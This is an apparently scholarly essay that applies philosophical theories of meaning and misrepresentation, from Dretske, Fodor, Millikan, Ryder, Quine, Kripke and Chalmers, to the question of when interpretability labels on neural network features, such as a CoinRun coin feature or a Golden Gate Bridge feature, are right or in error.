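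Defining a state's meaning as the information it carries rules out error, because a state cannot carry false information. Dretske therefore limited the definition to the learning period, when conditions are good. For example, a teacher trains a learner in clear light to tell dogs from foxes and stuffed dogs, until the state occurs only when a dog is present. The state then means "dog", and the learner starts to rely on it. If a fox in poor light later triggers the state, it still means "dog", so the learner has made a mistake.

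The coin case would work the same way. If the feature was active during training only when a coin was on the screen, it means "coin", and its response to the background shape was an error.

Fodor's first objection is that no principled line separates learning a word from really using it. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on the correct use, if they ever do. Cummins adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If only perfect performance counts as having learned, there may be no learning periods.

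The first part of this objection seems not to apply to networks, because engineers can stop training and freeze the weights. The CoinRun network's weights stopped changing after about 2 billion time steps of training. But the engineers chose when to stop for their own reasons, so the coin feature could have settled long before then or could still have been changing.

A company usually trains a language model on a large collection of text, then fine-tunes it on example conversations, and then rewards it for good answers. Suppose a feature responds to all false statements after the first phase, but only to an assistant's lies after the last. If the learning period in Dretske's theory ended with the first phase, the feature now fails whenever it does not respond to a false statement in a novel. If the period ended with the last phase, the feature is working properly. A customer who fine-tunes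 the model again might start a new learning period. Each phase has an exact end, but Dretske's theory does not determine which of these is the end of the learning period.

Fodor's second objection is that the learner would have made the same mistakes during the learning period in the same circumstances. Suppose a learner mistakes a fox for a dog after training. If the same fox had appeared in the same light just before training ended, it would have triggered the same state. So even during the learning period, the state carried only the information "dog or fox". Appealing to the teacher's intention that the learner pick out dogs doesn't solve the problem, because that intention is itself a mental state with a meaning, and the theory was supposed to explain where such meanings come from.

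This objection is stronger for a network, because researchers don't have to imagine how it would have responded at the end of training. The copy saved after the last training step has the same weights as the finished network, so if the finished network responds to the yellow-brown shape, that copy does too.

The shape may also have appeared during training, since CoinRun reuses a small stock of visual patterns. Suppose a similar scene came up once every 10 million time steps, or about 200 times in all, and the feature was active on a total of 50 million steps. The probability of a coin given the feature was then at most 0.999996. Dretske's standard requires a probability of 1, so by that standard the feature did not carry the information "coin". A lower standard, such as 99%, would allow us to call the response an error, but we would have to justify the number we chose. The feature would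 also fail this lower standard early in training, when the weights are still close to random.

The designers' intentions would not be a good guide either. They wanted the agent to seek coins, but agents trained on ordinary levels ran past the coin when researchers moved it. Other theories use differences in training that don't depend on anyone's intentions. For example, the game gives a reward for touching a coin but never for touching a background shape.

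### What a state was selected or recruited to do

Suppose some rabbits are born with neurons that respond to dogs and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so more of the rabbits survive and pass the neurons on. According to selected-function theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped develop, the function of these neurons is to do what earlier neurons of that kind did that led natural selection to favour them. On this view, responding to a dog-shaped bush is an error, because freezing near bushes did not help earlier rabbits survive.

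Unlike Dretske's theory, these theories do not require perfection. As *Learning and Selection* (2008) points out, most sperm never fertilise an egg, though that is their function, and a badly deformed heart still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, the coin feature could have the function of detecting coins even if it made mistakes throughout training. If training kept the feature because it responded to coins, its response to the background shape was an error.

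It is hard to say exactly what the selected state was useful for detecting. Rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog survive just as well as rabbits that freeze only at dogs. Millikan and Neander reply that dogs explain the survival, because dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not. Nicholas Agar argued that the neurons should then mean something like "predator", since what matters to the rabbit is being eaten. Usher (2004) makes the same point in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. If their neurons mean whatever made the response useful, they mean "food" and not "fly". By the same reasoning, the coin feature might mean "reward nearby". Its response to the background shape would still be an error, but "coin" would be the wrong label.

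It is unclear whether training is a kind of selection. According to *Learning and Selection*, selection requires repeated copying, variation among the copies, and surroundings in which some variants leave more copies than others. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but a rock's hardness has no function because rocks do not reproduce. The paper concludes that many kinds of learning are not selection. The best candidate for learning that is selection is a pigeon learning to peck a button for food, where the rewarded behaviour becomes more common and other behaviours become rarer.

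The CoinRun agent learned in a somewhat similar way, so its actions may have selected functions. The case for its features is weaker because, although each version of the network is in a sense a modified copy of the previous one, there is usually only one version at a time, so versions don't compete. Developers who train ten networks and keep the best are sorting them, as waves sort rocks, unless they then copy and vary the best one.

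Millikan offers another explanation of how learned states get their functions. The brain's mechanisms for forming beliefs evolved by natural selection, and a new belief derives its function from the mechanism that produced it. People designed the training methods for networks, so a network's features would derive their functions from human purposes. The features would then have meanings only because people's thoughts already do. That would be acceptable for a fuel gauge, whose function also comes from its makers, but causal theories are meant to explain how a physical system could have meanings of its own.

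Dretske later argued, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), that internal states can acquire functions through individual learning. He distinguished what triggers a movement on one occasion from what explains why an internal state came to produce that movement. A state acquires the function of indicating dogs if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicated dogs. The yellow-brown shape triggered the rise in the CoinRun model's estimate, but coins presumably explain why training connected the feature to the estimate. On this account, the feature therefore means "coin", and its response to the shape was an error.

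Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, objects that this account faces the distality problem. Learning connects a state to behaviour as much because of the local signs of a dog, such as its shape and bark, as because of the dog itself, so the state could mean some combination of these signs. Ryder reports that Dretske agreed, in correspondence, that he had difficulty explaining how a state can represent anything beyond its local signs. In CoinRun, a yellow curve on the screen explains the feature's role at least as well as a coin does, and the background shape really was a yellowish curve.

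Dretske tried to solve this problem in 1986 with an example that Cummins discusses in detail. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, swimming towards magnetic north takes them down, away from the oxygen near the surface that would kill them. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Its magnets misrepresented its surroundings if they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, but if they represent the direction of the magnetic field, they were accurate and the bacterium died because it had been moved.

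Dretske thought that a bacterium this simple gives no reason to prefer the first reading. He then imagined an organism that can find oxygen-free water through magnetism or temperature, with one internal state that responds to either. That state correlates reliably with oxygen-free water, but not with magnetism or temperature alone. Someone could still say it means "magnetic signal or temperature signal". Dretske replied that if an organism keeps learning new signs, there is no fixed list of signals for the state to mean.

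This suggests a way to compare features in networks. A coin feature that responds only to one pattern of pixels is like the bacterium's magnets, so "yellow curve" describes it as well as "coin" does. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to photographs and to text in several languages, which have little in common apart from the bridge, so the broader label has more support. But once the weights are frozen, a feature can't acquire new signs. The list of inputs that activate it is then long but fixed, and Dretske's reply no longer rules out the reading "any of these inputs".

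### The first cause and the source of the tuning

Jesse Prinz combined Dretske's interest in learning with a condition about other possible situations. On his theory, a concept means "dog" if dogs would reliably cause it in similar possible worlds and a dog was its incipient cause, the cause that gave rise to it (Artiga, 2012, *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*). A fox that triggers the concept in poor light does not affect its meaning unless a fox was the incipient cause.

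Artiga objects that Prinz's theory gives a concept's first cause too much influence. Suppose you first formed a concept when you saw a caiman, then used it for crocodiles for the rest of your life. On Prinz's theory, the concept means "caiman", so you have been wrong about nearly every crocodile you have seen. Prinz could say that a new concept replaced the old one, but then there would have to be a definite moment when applying it to one crocodile was a mistake and applying it to the next was not. Meanings seem to change gradually, and a theory that depends on a first cause cannot account for that.

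The objection is stronger for networks. A unit has some activation for every input from the first training step, when its weights are random, so the first thing to strongly activate the future coin feature could have been a patch of sky. Ryder describes Prinz's incipient cause differently, as whatever explains why someone acquired the concept. On that reading coins are a better candidate, but we would then need to know when one part of the training data explains a feature.

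Ryder's theory starts from a proposed learning rule for pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cerebral cortex. Each cell has several main branches that receive signals from other cells. Under this rule, each branch adjusts its connections until all the branches contribute equally to the cell's output. For example, one branch might receive signals about green balls and beaks, and another might receive signals about whistles and feathers. Green balls and whistles rarely occur together, so those signals can't help the branches match each other. Beaks and feathers do occur together, so their connections grow stronger while the other two fade, and the cell ends up responding to birds.

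Beaks and feathers occur together because birds are a kind of animal with an evolutionary history that explains both. Ryder calls such a kind a source of correlation, and argues that a cell represents the source that explains how its branches came to match. This also addresses the distality problem, because the cell represents the source rather than signs of it, such as beaks and feathers.

Ryder then considers a cell that is becoming tuned to cats when a dog that looks like a cat activates it. Three of the cell's branches match on the dog and two do not. The cell adjusts one of those two so that the branch responds more to the dog, which makes the branches match less well overall. Later encounters with cats reverse the change. The dog is part of the cell's history but does not explain the cell's success, so the cell means "cat" and its response to the dog was an error. If cats and dogs both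 explain the cell's success, the cell confuses the two kinds, and Ryder calls it "equivocal".

This partly answers Fodor's second objection. A fox that appears during learning becomes part of the meaning only if it helps explain how the state became successful, not just because the state responds to it.

Most artificial networks do not use Ryder's learning rule, but researchers could similarly ask which training examples moved the feature's weights towards their final values. The yellow-brown shape probably moved the weights away from those values, because the network's estimate rose without any extra reward to justify it. On this view, the feature's response to the shape was an error.

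It is less certain that the feature means "coin". The background shape was next to a wall, and a coin and a wall mark the end of every ordinary level. If the feature relies on both signs, the end of the level is the source that explains why they go together, and the label would have to change from "coin" to "end of the level". The response to the background shape would still be an error.

### Theories that look at present responses

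In a 2004 reply to an article by Ryder, Marius Usher argues that Ryder's theory does not need biological functions. Cells may have evolved to make useful predictions, but a cell that represents cats could have become tuned to a different kind of thing and been just as useful, so its function does not explain why it represents cats in particular. Usher proposes that a state represents the thing with which it shares the most mutual information, a measure of how much knowing about one reduces uncertainty about the other. On this view, errors are a normal result of noisy processing, and a cell can mean "cat" even if dogs sometimes activate it.

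Usher supports this with an experiment on monkeys by Freedman and colleagues. The monkeys first learned to distinguish cats from dogs, and some of their neurons came to respond to cats. After the task changed, some of these neurons responded instead to animals with long legs. Usher argues that a theory based on history should probably still count them as cat neurons, although they now signal long legs. This is a good objection to any theory that defines what a neuron represents by its most common past cause. It is less damaging to Ryder, who allows that cats can stop explaining a cell's success as the cell becomes tuned to something else.

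Usher's view also fits the way researchers study networks, since they can measure how a model's features respond without having its training records. If meaning depended on history, the features in two identical files of weights could have different meanings because the files came from different training runs. Philosophers discuss a human version of this case called Swampman, a creature that forms by chance in a swamp and is physically identical to a normal person. Historical theories imply that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, and Usher counts this against the theories.

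The main objection to Usher's view is that it can favour meanings that are too specific. Usher compares candidate meanings by how likely the state is when each one is present. Suppose the coin feature is active for 90% of all coins and 99% of coins in plain view. "Coin in plain view" then scores higher than "coin", so a response to a half-hidden coin would count as an error. Ryder raises this problem for all theories that rely on how well a state correlates with its cause, since the correlation is always stronger under ideal conditions.

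If the feature is active for 95% of yellow-brown curves next to a wall, the description "yellow-brown curve next to a wall" also does better than "coin". The feature's response to the background shape would then be correct, and its responses to ordinary coins would be errors. We could avoid this by allowing only natural candidates such as "coin", but Ryder objects that a theory of meaning should explain why we find some categories natural rather than assume that they are.

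Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, also does not depend on history. A fox can cause the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped causing it, dogs could continue. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. A state means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because of that law, while the law does not depend on those other causes. The dependence has to hold at a given moment, whatever the order of learning. Pavlov's dogs salivate at a bell only because they first salivated at food, but salivation does not mean "food".

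On this theory, the background shape activates the coin feature only because coins do, so the feature means "coin" and the response was an error. Researchers can check this by changing the game or the network, but the result depends on what they change:

| Change | Do coins still activate the feature? | Does the background shape? |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the coins in blue | No | Yes |
| Redraw the background shape in blue | Yes | No |
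| Edit the weights so that yellow curves have no effect | No | No |

Fodor's theory requires that the shape stop activating the feature whenever coins stop activating it, which is true of the third change but not the first. It also requires that coins keep activating the feature when the shape stops, which is true of the second change but not the third. The theory therefore gives the right answer only if we test the first requirement with one kind of change and the second with another. Cummins makes this objection using mice and shrews, which look alike to most people. Cummins admits to having no decisive argument against someone who accepts using different changes for the two tests, but doubts that such a complicated condition could explain why a state means what it does.

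Two further objections are particularly relevant to networks. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that an electrode can set off a brain state whether or not dogs can. Steering a network is the equivalent, and it does not depend on coins. Fodor discussed the distality problem. If dogs caused the state through only one visual pattern, the theory would imply that the state means the pattern, because the dogs' ability to cause the state would depend on the pattern's ability to cause it, and not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption unrealistic for dogs, which people can recognise in many ways. It is more realistic for the coins in a video game that draws them from a small stock of pictures.

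The theories mostly count the response to the background shape as an error, but for different reasons, and they need different evidence:

| Theory | Verdict on the coin feature | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, 1981 | Probably correct, as "coin or coin-like shape" | Everything that activated the feature in the learning period |
| Millikan and Neander | Error, if training gave the feature a function | What made the feature useful |
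| Dretske, 1988 | Error, unless the feature means "yellow curve" | Why training linked the feature to the estimate |
| Prinz | Error only if a coin gave rise to the feature | How the feature began |
| Ryder | Error, though the feature may mean "end of the level" | Which examples shaped the weights |
| Usher | Depends on which meanings we compare | How often each candidate activates the feature now |
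| Fodor | Error, if we mix two kinds of change | What happens when each connection breaks |

### Why doorknobs produce the concept of a doorknob

Fodor also asked how anyone can acquire a new concept. In a typical experiment, a person sorts cards into "flurg" and "not flurg" and finds out after each card whether the answer was right. If "flurg" means green, the person succeeds by guessing that the flurg cards are the green ones and checking this guess against the results. But someone who can make that guess already has the concept of green. Fodor concluded that this kind of learning can at most combine concepts the person already has.

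This would matter less if most concepts were combinations of a few simple ones. Fodor argued that they are not, because most words have no definition. For example, "cover with paint" does not define the verb "paint", since an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint but does not paint them. In 1975 and 1981 he concluded that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate, including "carburetor". Laurence and Margolis reject this conclusion in *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002), but they think the argument deserves as serious an answer as the puzzles of Goodman, Quine and Kripke.

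Fodor later allowed that concepts might be neither learned nor innate, but produced by some unknown brain process that involves no reasoning. This raised what he called the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem. If no reasoning connects the experience to the concept, it is hard to explain why people usually get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs, and not from teapots or a blow to the head. In 1998 he answered that being a doorknob partly consists in how doorknobs affect us. On this view, a doorknob is something with the property that human minds come to represent after experience of typical doorknobs, so it is unsurprising that doorknobs produce the concept.

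Laurence and Margolis find this answer ingenious but unnecessary, and object that an unknown brain process explains nothing. The answer would not work for CoinRun either, because the game's code determines what a coin is, regardless of how the network responds to it.

Their own explanation is that people collect information about the things they meet. A child who sees a zebra for the first time starts a mental record of its shape, stripes and movements, and assumes that zebras share a hidden nature that makes them zebras. Similar animals then activate the record, but if the child learns that one of them was a painted horse, they will no longer judge it to be a zebra. These two habits keep the concept connected to zebras. They also explain why painted horses activate it only because zebras do, and not the other way round, as Fodor's theory of meaning requires.

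Laurence and Margolis cite experiments that suggest young children have both habits. Barbara Landau and colleagues showed three-year-olds an unfamiliar object and called it a "dax". The children accepted 95% of new objects as daxes when the shape matched and 60% when it differed. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds about objects that had lost their insides or their outsides. For things like dogs, the children were more likely to say that losing the insides changed what the object was or what it could do than to say this about losing the outsides. These biases could support the proposed way of learning, but the studies did not follow a child acquiring a new concept from start to finish.

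In 2008 Fodor replied that learning facts about zebras might give someone the concept of a zebra without the person having learned that concept. He added that someone could acquire a whole theory of the planets through a blow to the head. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) answer that unusual cases like this don't show that concept learning is impossible. They argue that perception and thought ordinarily collect relevant information about zebras, which is their function, and that it is no accident that the resulting concept applies to zebras.

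Fodor also asked what makes someone learn one rather than the other of two concepts that apply to exactly the same things. Margolis and Laurence reply that such concepts can differ in their form or in the inferences people draw from them. Two features in a network could likewise have the same activations on every input but different effects on the output.

Part of the doorknob problem has a simple answer for networks. Training changes the weights whose inputs are active, as it did in the two-input unit that learned from red balls and blue cubes, so coins change the weights that respond to coin pixels. This explains why coins, and not enemies, produce the coin feature, and the network does not need to form a hypothesis about coins first. But the same weight changes would occur if the feature were becoming a detector of yellow curves.

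Assuming that zebras have a hidden nature helps a child separate them from things that only look like them. The CoinRun network seems to have no equivalent assumption. It processes one frame at a time and has no memory, so it cannot use later evidence that something was not a coin to correct an earlier response. Its estimate may have fallen back after one frame simply because the picture had changed. A language model can take in new information within a conversation, so researchers could test whether one of its features responds to such a correction. They could describe a striped animal at a zoo until a "zebra" feature becomes active, then add that the animal is a painted horse, and check whether the feature's activation falls when the text next refers to the animal. The text would have to avoid the word "zebra", which might activate the feature by itself.

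## Whether a network unit has one correct label

The philosophers behind these theories disagree about what gives a mental state its meaning, but they generally assume it has one. If network features also have meanings, a label can be right or wrong about inputs nobody has checked, and a given response either is or isn't a mistake. But W. V. O. Quine argued that words have no determinate meaning, and Saul Kripke set out a related argument based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue" concerns which predictions our evidence supports rather than what words mean, though it looks similar.

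### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator guesses that this means "rabbit", then points to other things and asks "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a second translator could decide the word means "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still on the rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so the speaker's answers fit both translations.

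Quine thought that the only relevant facts are about the speaker's observable behaviour. Both translations fit these facts, so he concluded that there is no fact about which one is correct, not that the translators lacked the evidence to find it.

The same problem arises for a feature labelled "dog", since no picture shows a dog without its parts. The weights give researchers facts that Quine left out. For example, they might find that later layers use the feature to count, and that the count rises by one for each dog. This favours "dog" over "dog parts", because each dog has many parts. But a follower of Quine could reply that the later layers count groups of connected parts, which gives the same totals.

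In *Determinacy of Translation*, McGinn objects that Quine treats a bare logical possibility as serious science. McGinn argues that other people are no more likely to mean "undetached rabbit part" than newly observed electrons are to have a positive charge. This reply is reasonable for people, who have much in common with their translators, but weaker for networks, which sometimes divide things up in ways people would not expect. For instance, some of the maze agents that seemed to prefer yellow objects or lines were partly relying on the image's green channel.

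### Green and grue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines an object as grue if it is green before some specified time and blue thereafter. If that time is still in the future, every emerald found to be green so far is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations but predict different colours after that time. Goodman asked why the observations support the first prediction and not the second. The emeralds will in fact have some colour then, so the puzzle is only about which prediction the evidence supports.

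Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, considers several possible faults in "grue", including that it refers to a time and that it picks out an unnatural property. Goodman's answer was that "green" is more entrenched, because people have used it in far more predictions. That explains why people should prefer "green", but a network might not have learned the same habits. A language model trained on human writing is more likely to have learned them than a network trained on a video game.

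Access to the network makes this problem much easier. Suppose a feature responds to green emeralds in documents dated before 2030 and to blue ones in later documents. Someone who tested it only on existing documents would label it "green emerald". Researchers can discover the mistake before 2030 by changing the date in a document and running the network again.

Researchers can calculate a frozen network's response to any input, but they can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Researchers can avoid sampling only if they can prove from the weights how a unit responds. For the two-input unit trained on red balls and blue cubes, the formula shows how the unit treats every combination of colour and shape. Nobody can do this with a large model's formula, so its labels are still based on a sample of inputs.

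### Plus and quus

Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their earlier sums fit both functions, but if they meant "quus", they should have answered 5.

The sceptic assumes the person has perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. The sceptic concludes that if none of these facts shows that they meant addition, there is no fact about what they meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that Kripke presented this argument without endorsing it.

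An obvious reply is that the person was always disposed to answer 125, meaning that they would have given this answer if someone had asked. Kripke raises three objections to this reply:

- **Size.** People can only add numbers up to a certain size, so their dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for larger numbers.
- **Error.** Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions determine meaning, this person means "addition without carrying" and 28 is correct.
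- **Normativity.** A disposition determines what someone will answer, while a meaning is supposed to determine what they should answer.

A frozen network's weights determine its response to every possible input. If the network has a maximum input length, the number of possible inputs is also finite, which largely removes the first objection. A rival label that differs only on impossible inputs makes no practical difference.

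The objection about error is as strong as before. If a network answers 28 to 19 + 19, the weights might show exactly where it doesn't carry the 1, but not whether it is adding badly or correctly performing a different operation, addition without carrying. The training data might settle this, since 28 is an error if the target was 38. But that standard comes from outside the weights, and units in middle layers usually have no targets of their own.

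*Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) warns against confusing two senses of "function": what something does and what it is for. The weights determine only what a unit does. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argues that the standard account of physical computation can answer Kripke without circular reasoning. If Stabler is right, there can be a fact about whether a whole network computes addition. Researchers would still need to establish what one unit contributes before calling any of its responses mistakes.

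### When every number is visible

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank customer, Lucie, who cannot get a mortgage because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch it process her data. When she asks what the number 13,483 in one neuron's output means, the bank says it means nothing by itself.

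Cappelen and Dever argue that what an AI system represents depends on facts outside it, such as how it was trained. Chalmers (2025) discusses the same idea in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, using the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a planet where a different chemical looks and behaves like water. A person there could be internally just like someone on Earth, but their word "water" would refer to the other chemical. If network features work the same way, researchers need to know about a network's training and environment, as well as its weights, to determine what its features represent.

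Chalmers thinks that states also have "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. For many purposes, researchers could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". They would not need to know the liquid's chemistry, but they could not tell from the description which responses are errors.

### Concepts defined by examples

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) distinguishes a concept's extension, all the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its links to other concepts. For example, the meaning of "cat" includes that cats are animals and usually have fur. According to Räz, researchers using interpretability methods specify or recognise a concept from a limited number of examples. These are only part of the concept's extension, so they leave its meaning open. Where people see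 a plane in a picture, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Räz considers this a version of Quine's problem, but it is easier to solve. Some shiny tubes are not planes, so researchers can show the network a metal pipe with bars and see whether the unit responds. They could not use a picture to test whether a unit represents planes or undetached plane parts, because any picture of one also shows the other. The rival labels for wolves and snow, or for truth and compliance, can be tested like those for planes and tubes, because they predict different responses to some possible input.

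Räz also applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation in a limited set may still be false, because the true one may not be in the set. If the list of properties that Network Dissection uses includes "plane" but not "shiny tube", the method can label a unit "plane" even when the unit is responding to the tube. People who inspect the images themselves are not limited to the list, but they can only suggest properties that occur to them.

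Räz argues that when a synthetic image and a concept activation vector suggest the same property, they are better evidence together than either is alone, because the two methods can fail for different reasons. But people have to interpret the synthetic image and choose the examples for the vector, so both methods could miss a property that nobody has thought of.

Räz also suggests creating artificial datasets with labels for intermediate properties, such as body parts and textures, and for the final classes. Researchers could then check whether a method finds properties that they know are in the images. Nicolson and colleagues' pictures of coloured shapes show how useful such control can be. Räz says that for more complicated images, it is hard to find a principled way to choose which intermediate properties to label. The network could also use a combination of properties that has no label.

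### Information and use

Chalmers notes that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet can also respond to other bridges. Suppose researchers test it on 100 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and 300 about other bridges, including 32 about reddish suspension bridges. The feature is active on 95 of the Golden Gate passages, 30 of the 32 passages about other reddish suspension bridges, and none of the rest. These invented results give the following scores for three labels.

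| Label | Share of activating passages that fit the label | Share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 76% | 95% |
| bridge | 100% | 31% |
| reddish suspension bridge | 100% | 95% |

The last label fits best, but that does not mean the feature represents reddish suspension bridges. Chalmers says that many theories of content rely on information, use or both. A state represents something according to the information principle if it correlates with that thing under relevant conditions, and according to the use principle if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

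In this example, the two principles can support different labels. The correlations in the test favour "reddish suspension bridge", but when researchers amplified the real feature, Claude kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge, which favours the narrower label. The label also depends on which conditions count as relevant. If the training text rarely mentioned other reddish suspension bridges, "Golden Gate Bridge" would fit the correlation during training almost as well, and the 30 other responses could count as errors.

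Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough by itself to determine what a unit represents. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves the content indeterminate. A theory that combines the two still needs an account of what happens when they conflict. They conflict for the translation neuron, which responds to hospital staff but makes the output masculine.

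*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) describe three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a network represents a property. The conditions are that the activations carry information about the property, that the network uses that information to perform a task, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

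To test whether a network needs a property, researchers often fit a probe for it, delete the direction the probe finds, and repeat. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish the intended property from a confounder. For example, if a direction encodes both truth and compliance, deleting it removes both, so a change in the output doesn't show which one the network was using.

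Critics object that Harding's conditions tie representation to a particular task. Under these conditions, the bridge feature could represent the Golden Gate Bridge when the model answers travel questions and reddish suspension bridges when it describes photographs. *Representation in large language models* argues that this task dependence makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. But if a feature plays different roles in different tasks, a single label would hide the difference.

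*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls the third condition redundant for beliefs, and Chalmers treats it as a test of a theory of content, not as something that determines content. The condition requires only that the feature could be wrong, so meeting it does not establish whether the 30 responses to other bridges are errors.

### What later layers do with a feature

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that correlation alone can't solve the disjunction problem. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and a property. For example, if each unrelated feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing to match a property, we would expect about two false matches among 16,384 features and about 3,400 among 34 million.

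Landau and Keren recommend looking at a feature's function, including how the parts of the system that read it use it. They draw on Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, which allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. On this theory, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they can acquire it as Swampman acts, gets feedback and develops reliable ways of succeeding. Training could therefore give a network's features content even though the network has no evolutionary history.

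To apply this to the bridge feature, researchers would trace what later layers do with it. If later layers use it to supply facts about the Golden Gate Bridge, such as which city it is in, then a response to a reddish suspension bridge in Lisbon would be an error, because it would make the model more likely to place that bridge in San Francisco. If later layers instead use the feature to choose words such as "cable" and "tower", the response to the Lisbon bridge is useful and the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow. Researchers can intervene on the feature to test which is closer to the truth.

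Sceptics can reply that this moves the problem to the later layers, since we have to interpret them before we can say that they supply facts about a particular bridge. A language model's final output is words that people already understand, which makes interpretation easier but may mean that the feature's content depends on human readers. Later layers may also use one feature in several ways, some specific to San Francisco and others related to cables. Landau and Keren themselves ask whether it is coherent to assess content without specifying a task.

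### Labels as summaries

Some of these problems disappear if a label is just a useful summary of what a feature does. On this view, once researchers know when the bridge feature activates and what effects it has, they have nothing more to discover about its meaning. "Reddish suspension bridge" is the best of the three summaries tested. Someone looking for reviews of the Golden Gate Bridge could still use the narrower label and accept that 24% of the passages they find will be about other bridges. Those passages are errors only because of what that person is looking for. A summary can still be wrong if it incorrectly predicts how the feature will respond to new inputs.

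Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists can study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules. The best division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, detect deception or understand how the network handles new data. But Williams and colleagues still describe features as representations with content, so they do not claim that labels are only summaries.

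People can describe what happens inside a network in meaningful terms, but in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) questions whether this shows that the network's states have meanings of their own.

Chalmers replies to a more radical proposal, which is to explain AI systems without mentioning representations. He argues that a purely computational explanation might predict everything a system does, but would be hard for people to understand, would miss generalisations and would not give the system's reasons. Someone who treats labels as summaries can accept most of this, since a good summary is also easier to understand than a list of weights. They would disagree with Chalmers about whether the label describes a reason the network has.

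Anyone who denies that there are facts about meaning anywhere faces a more serious objection. If they say that all claims about meaning are false but some are useful enough to keep making, they need a rule for when to make them. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they have already denied that there are facts about whether anyone is following a rule.

Anyone who avoids this by saying that human words have meanings and network features do not would have to explain the difference. The encyclopedia quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the sceptical arguments apply to anything that supposedly has content, whether or not it is mental. If the arguments fail for people, anyone who thinks they succeed for networks needs a further argument to show it.

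### Features with no human equivalent

A feature may respond to a property for which people have no word. Boge uses the term "functional concept proxy" for a structure in a network that functions as a concept would on some set of tasks but fails to do so on some task outside that set. For example, a network might recognise dogs without connecting them to legs and fur, which would only become apparent on a task that requires the connection. Boge is reluctant to say that networks have concepts, partly because people can keep enriching a concept by linking it to others, and it is unclear whether current networks can.

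On this account, the bridge feature could stand in for the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge when the model answers travel questions, but not when it processes texts about Lisbon. Its responses to other bridges show that it is only a proxy, and researchers should state the tasks on which the label works. The definition is very permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there. Boge also sets aside doubts about meaning like Wittgenstein's, so the account leaves Kripke's sceptical challenge unresolved.

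A proxy can also work better than any human concept. Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for networks that rely on shortcuts, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds by using properties that generalise well to new data but that people can't recognise.

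Boge discusses AlphaFold2, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it predicted about two thirds of the test structures with experimental accuracy. A staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, had written that the original AlphaFold improved predictions without directly increasing our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. This would fit with AlphaFold2 using properties that people have no concept for, but it could also be combining many familiar properties in a complicated way.

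Colour words in different languages show how categories can fail to match. Räz describes research by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who explain colour vocabularies as a compromise between accuracy and having few categories. When the number of categories changes, the boundaries of all of them can move, so a word in one language may have no exact equivalent in another. Räz suggests that a network's concepts could depend on each other in a similar way, though the comparison is limited because colours exclude one another and many other concepts do not. "Blue" could then be the closest label for a feature that covers some greens and leaves out some blues. This mismatch would come from the label and need not mean that the feature is faulty.

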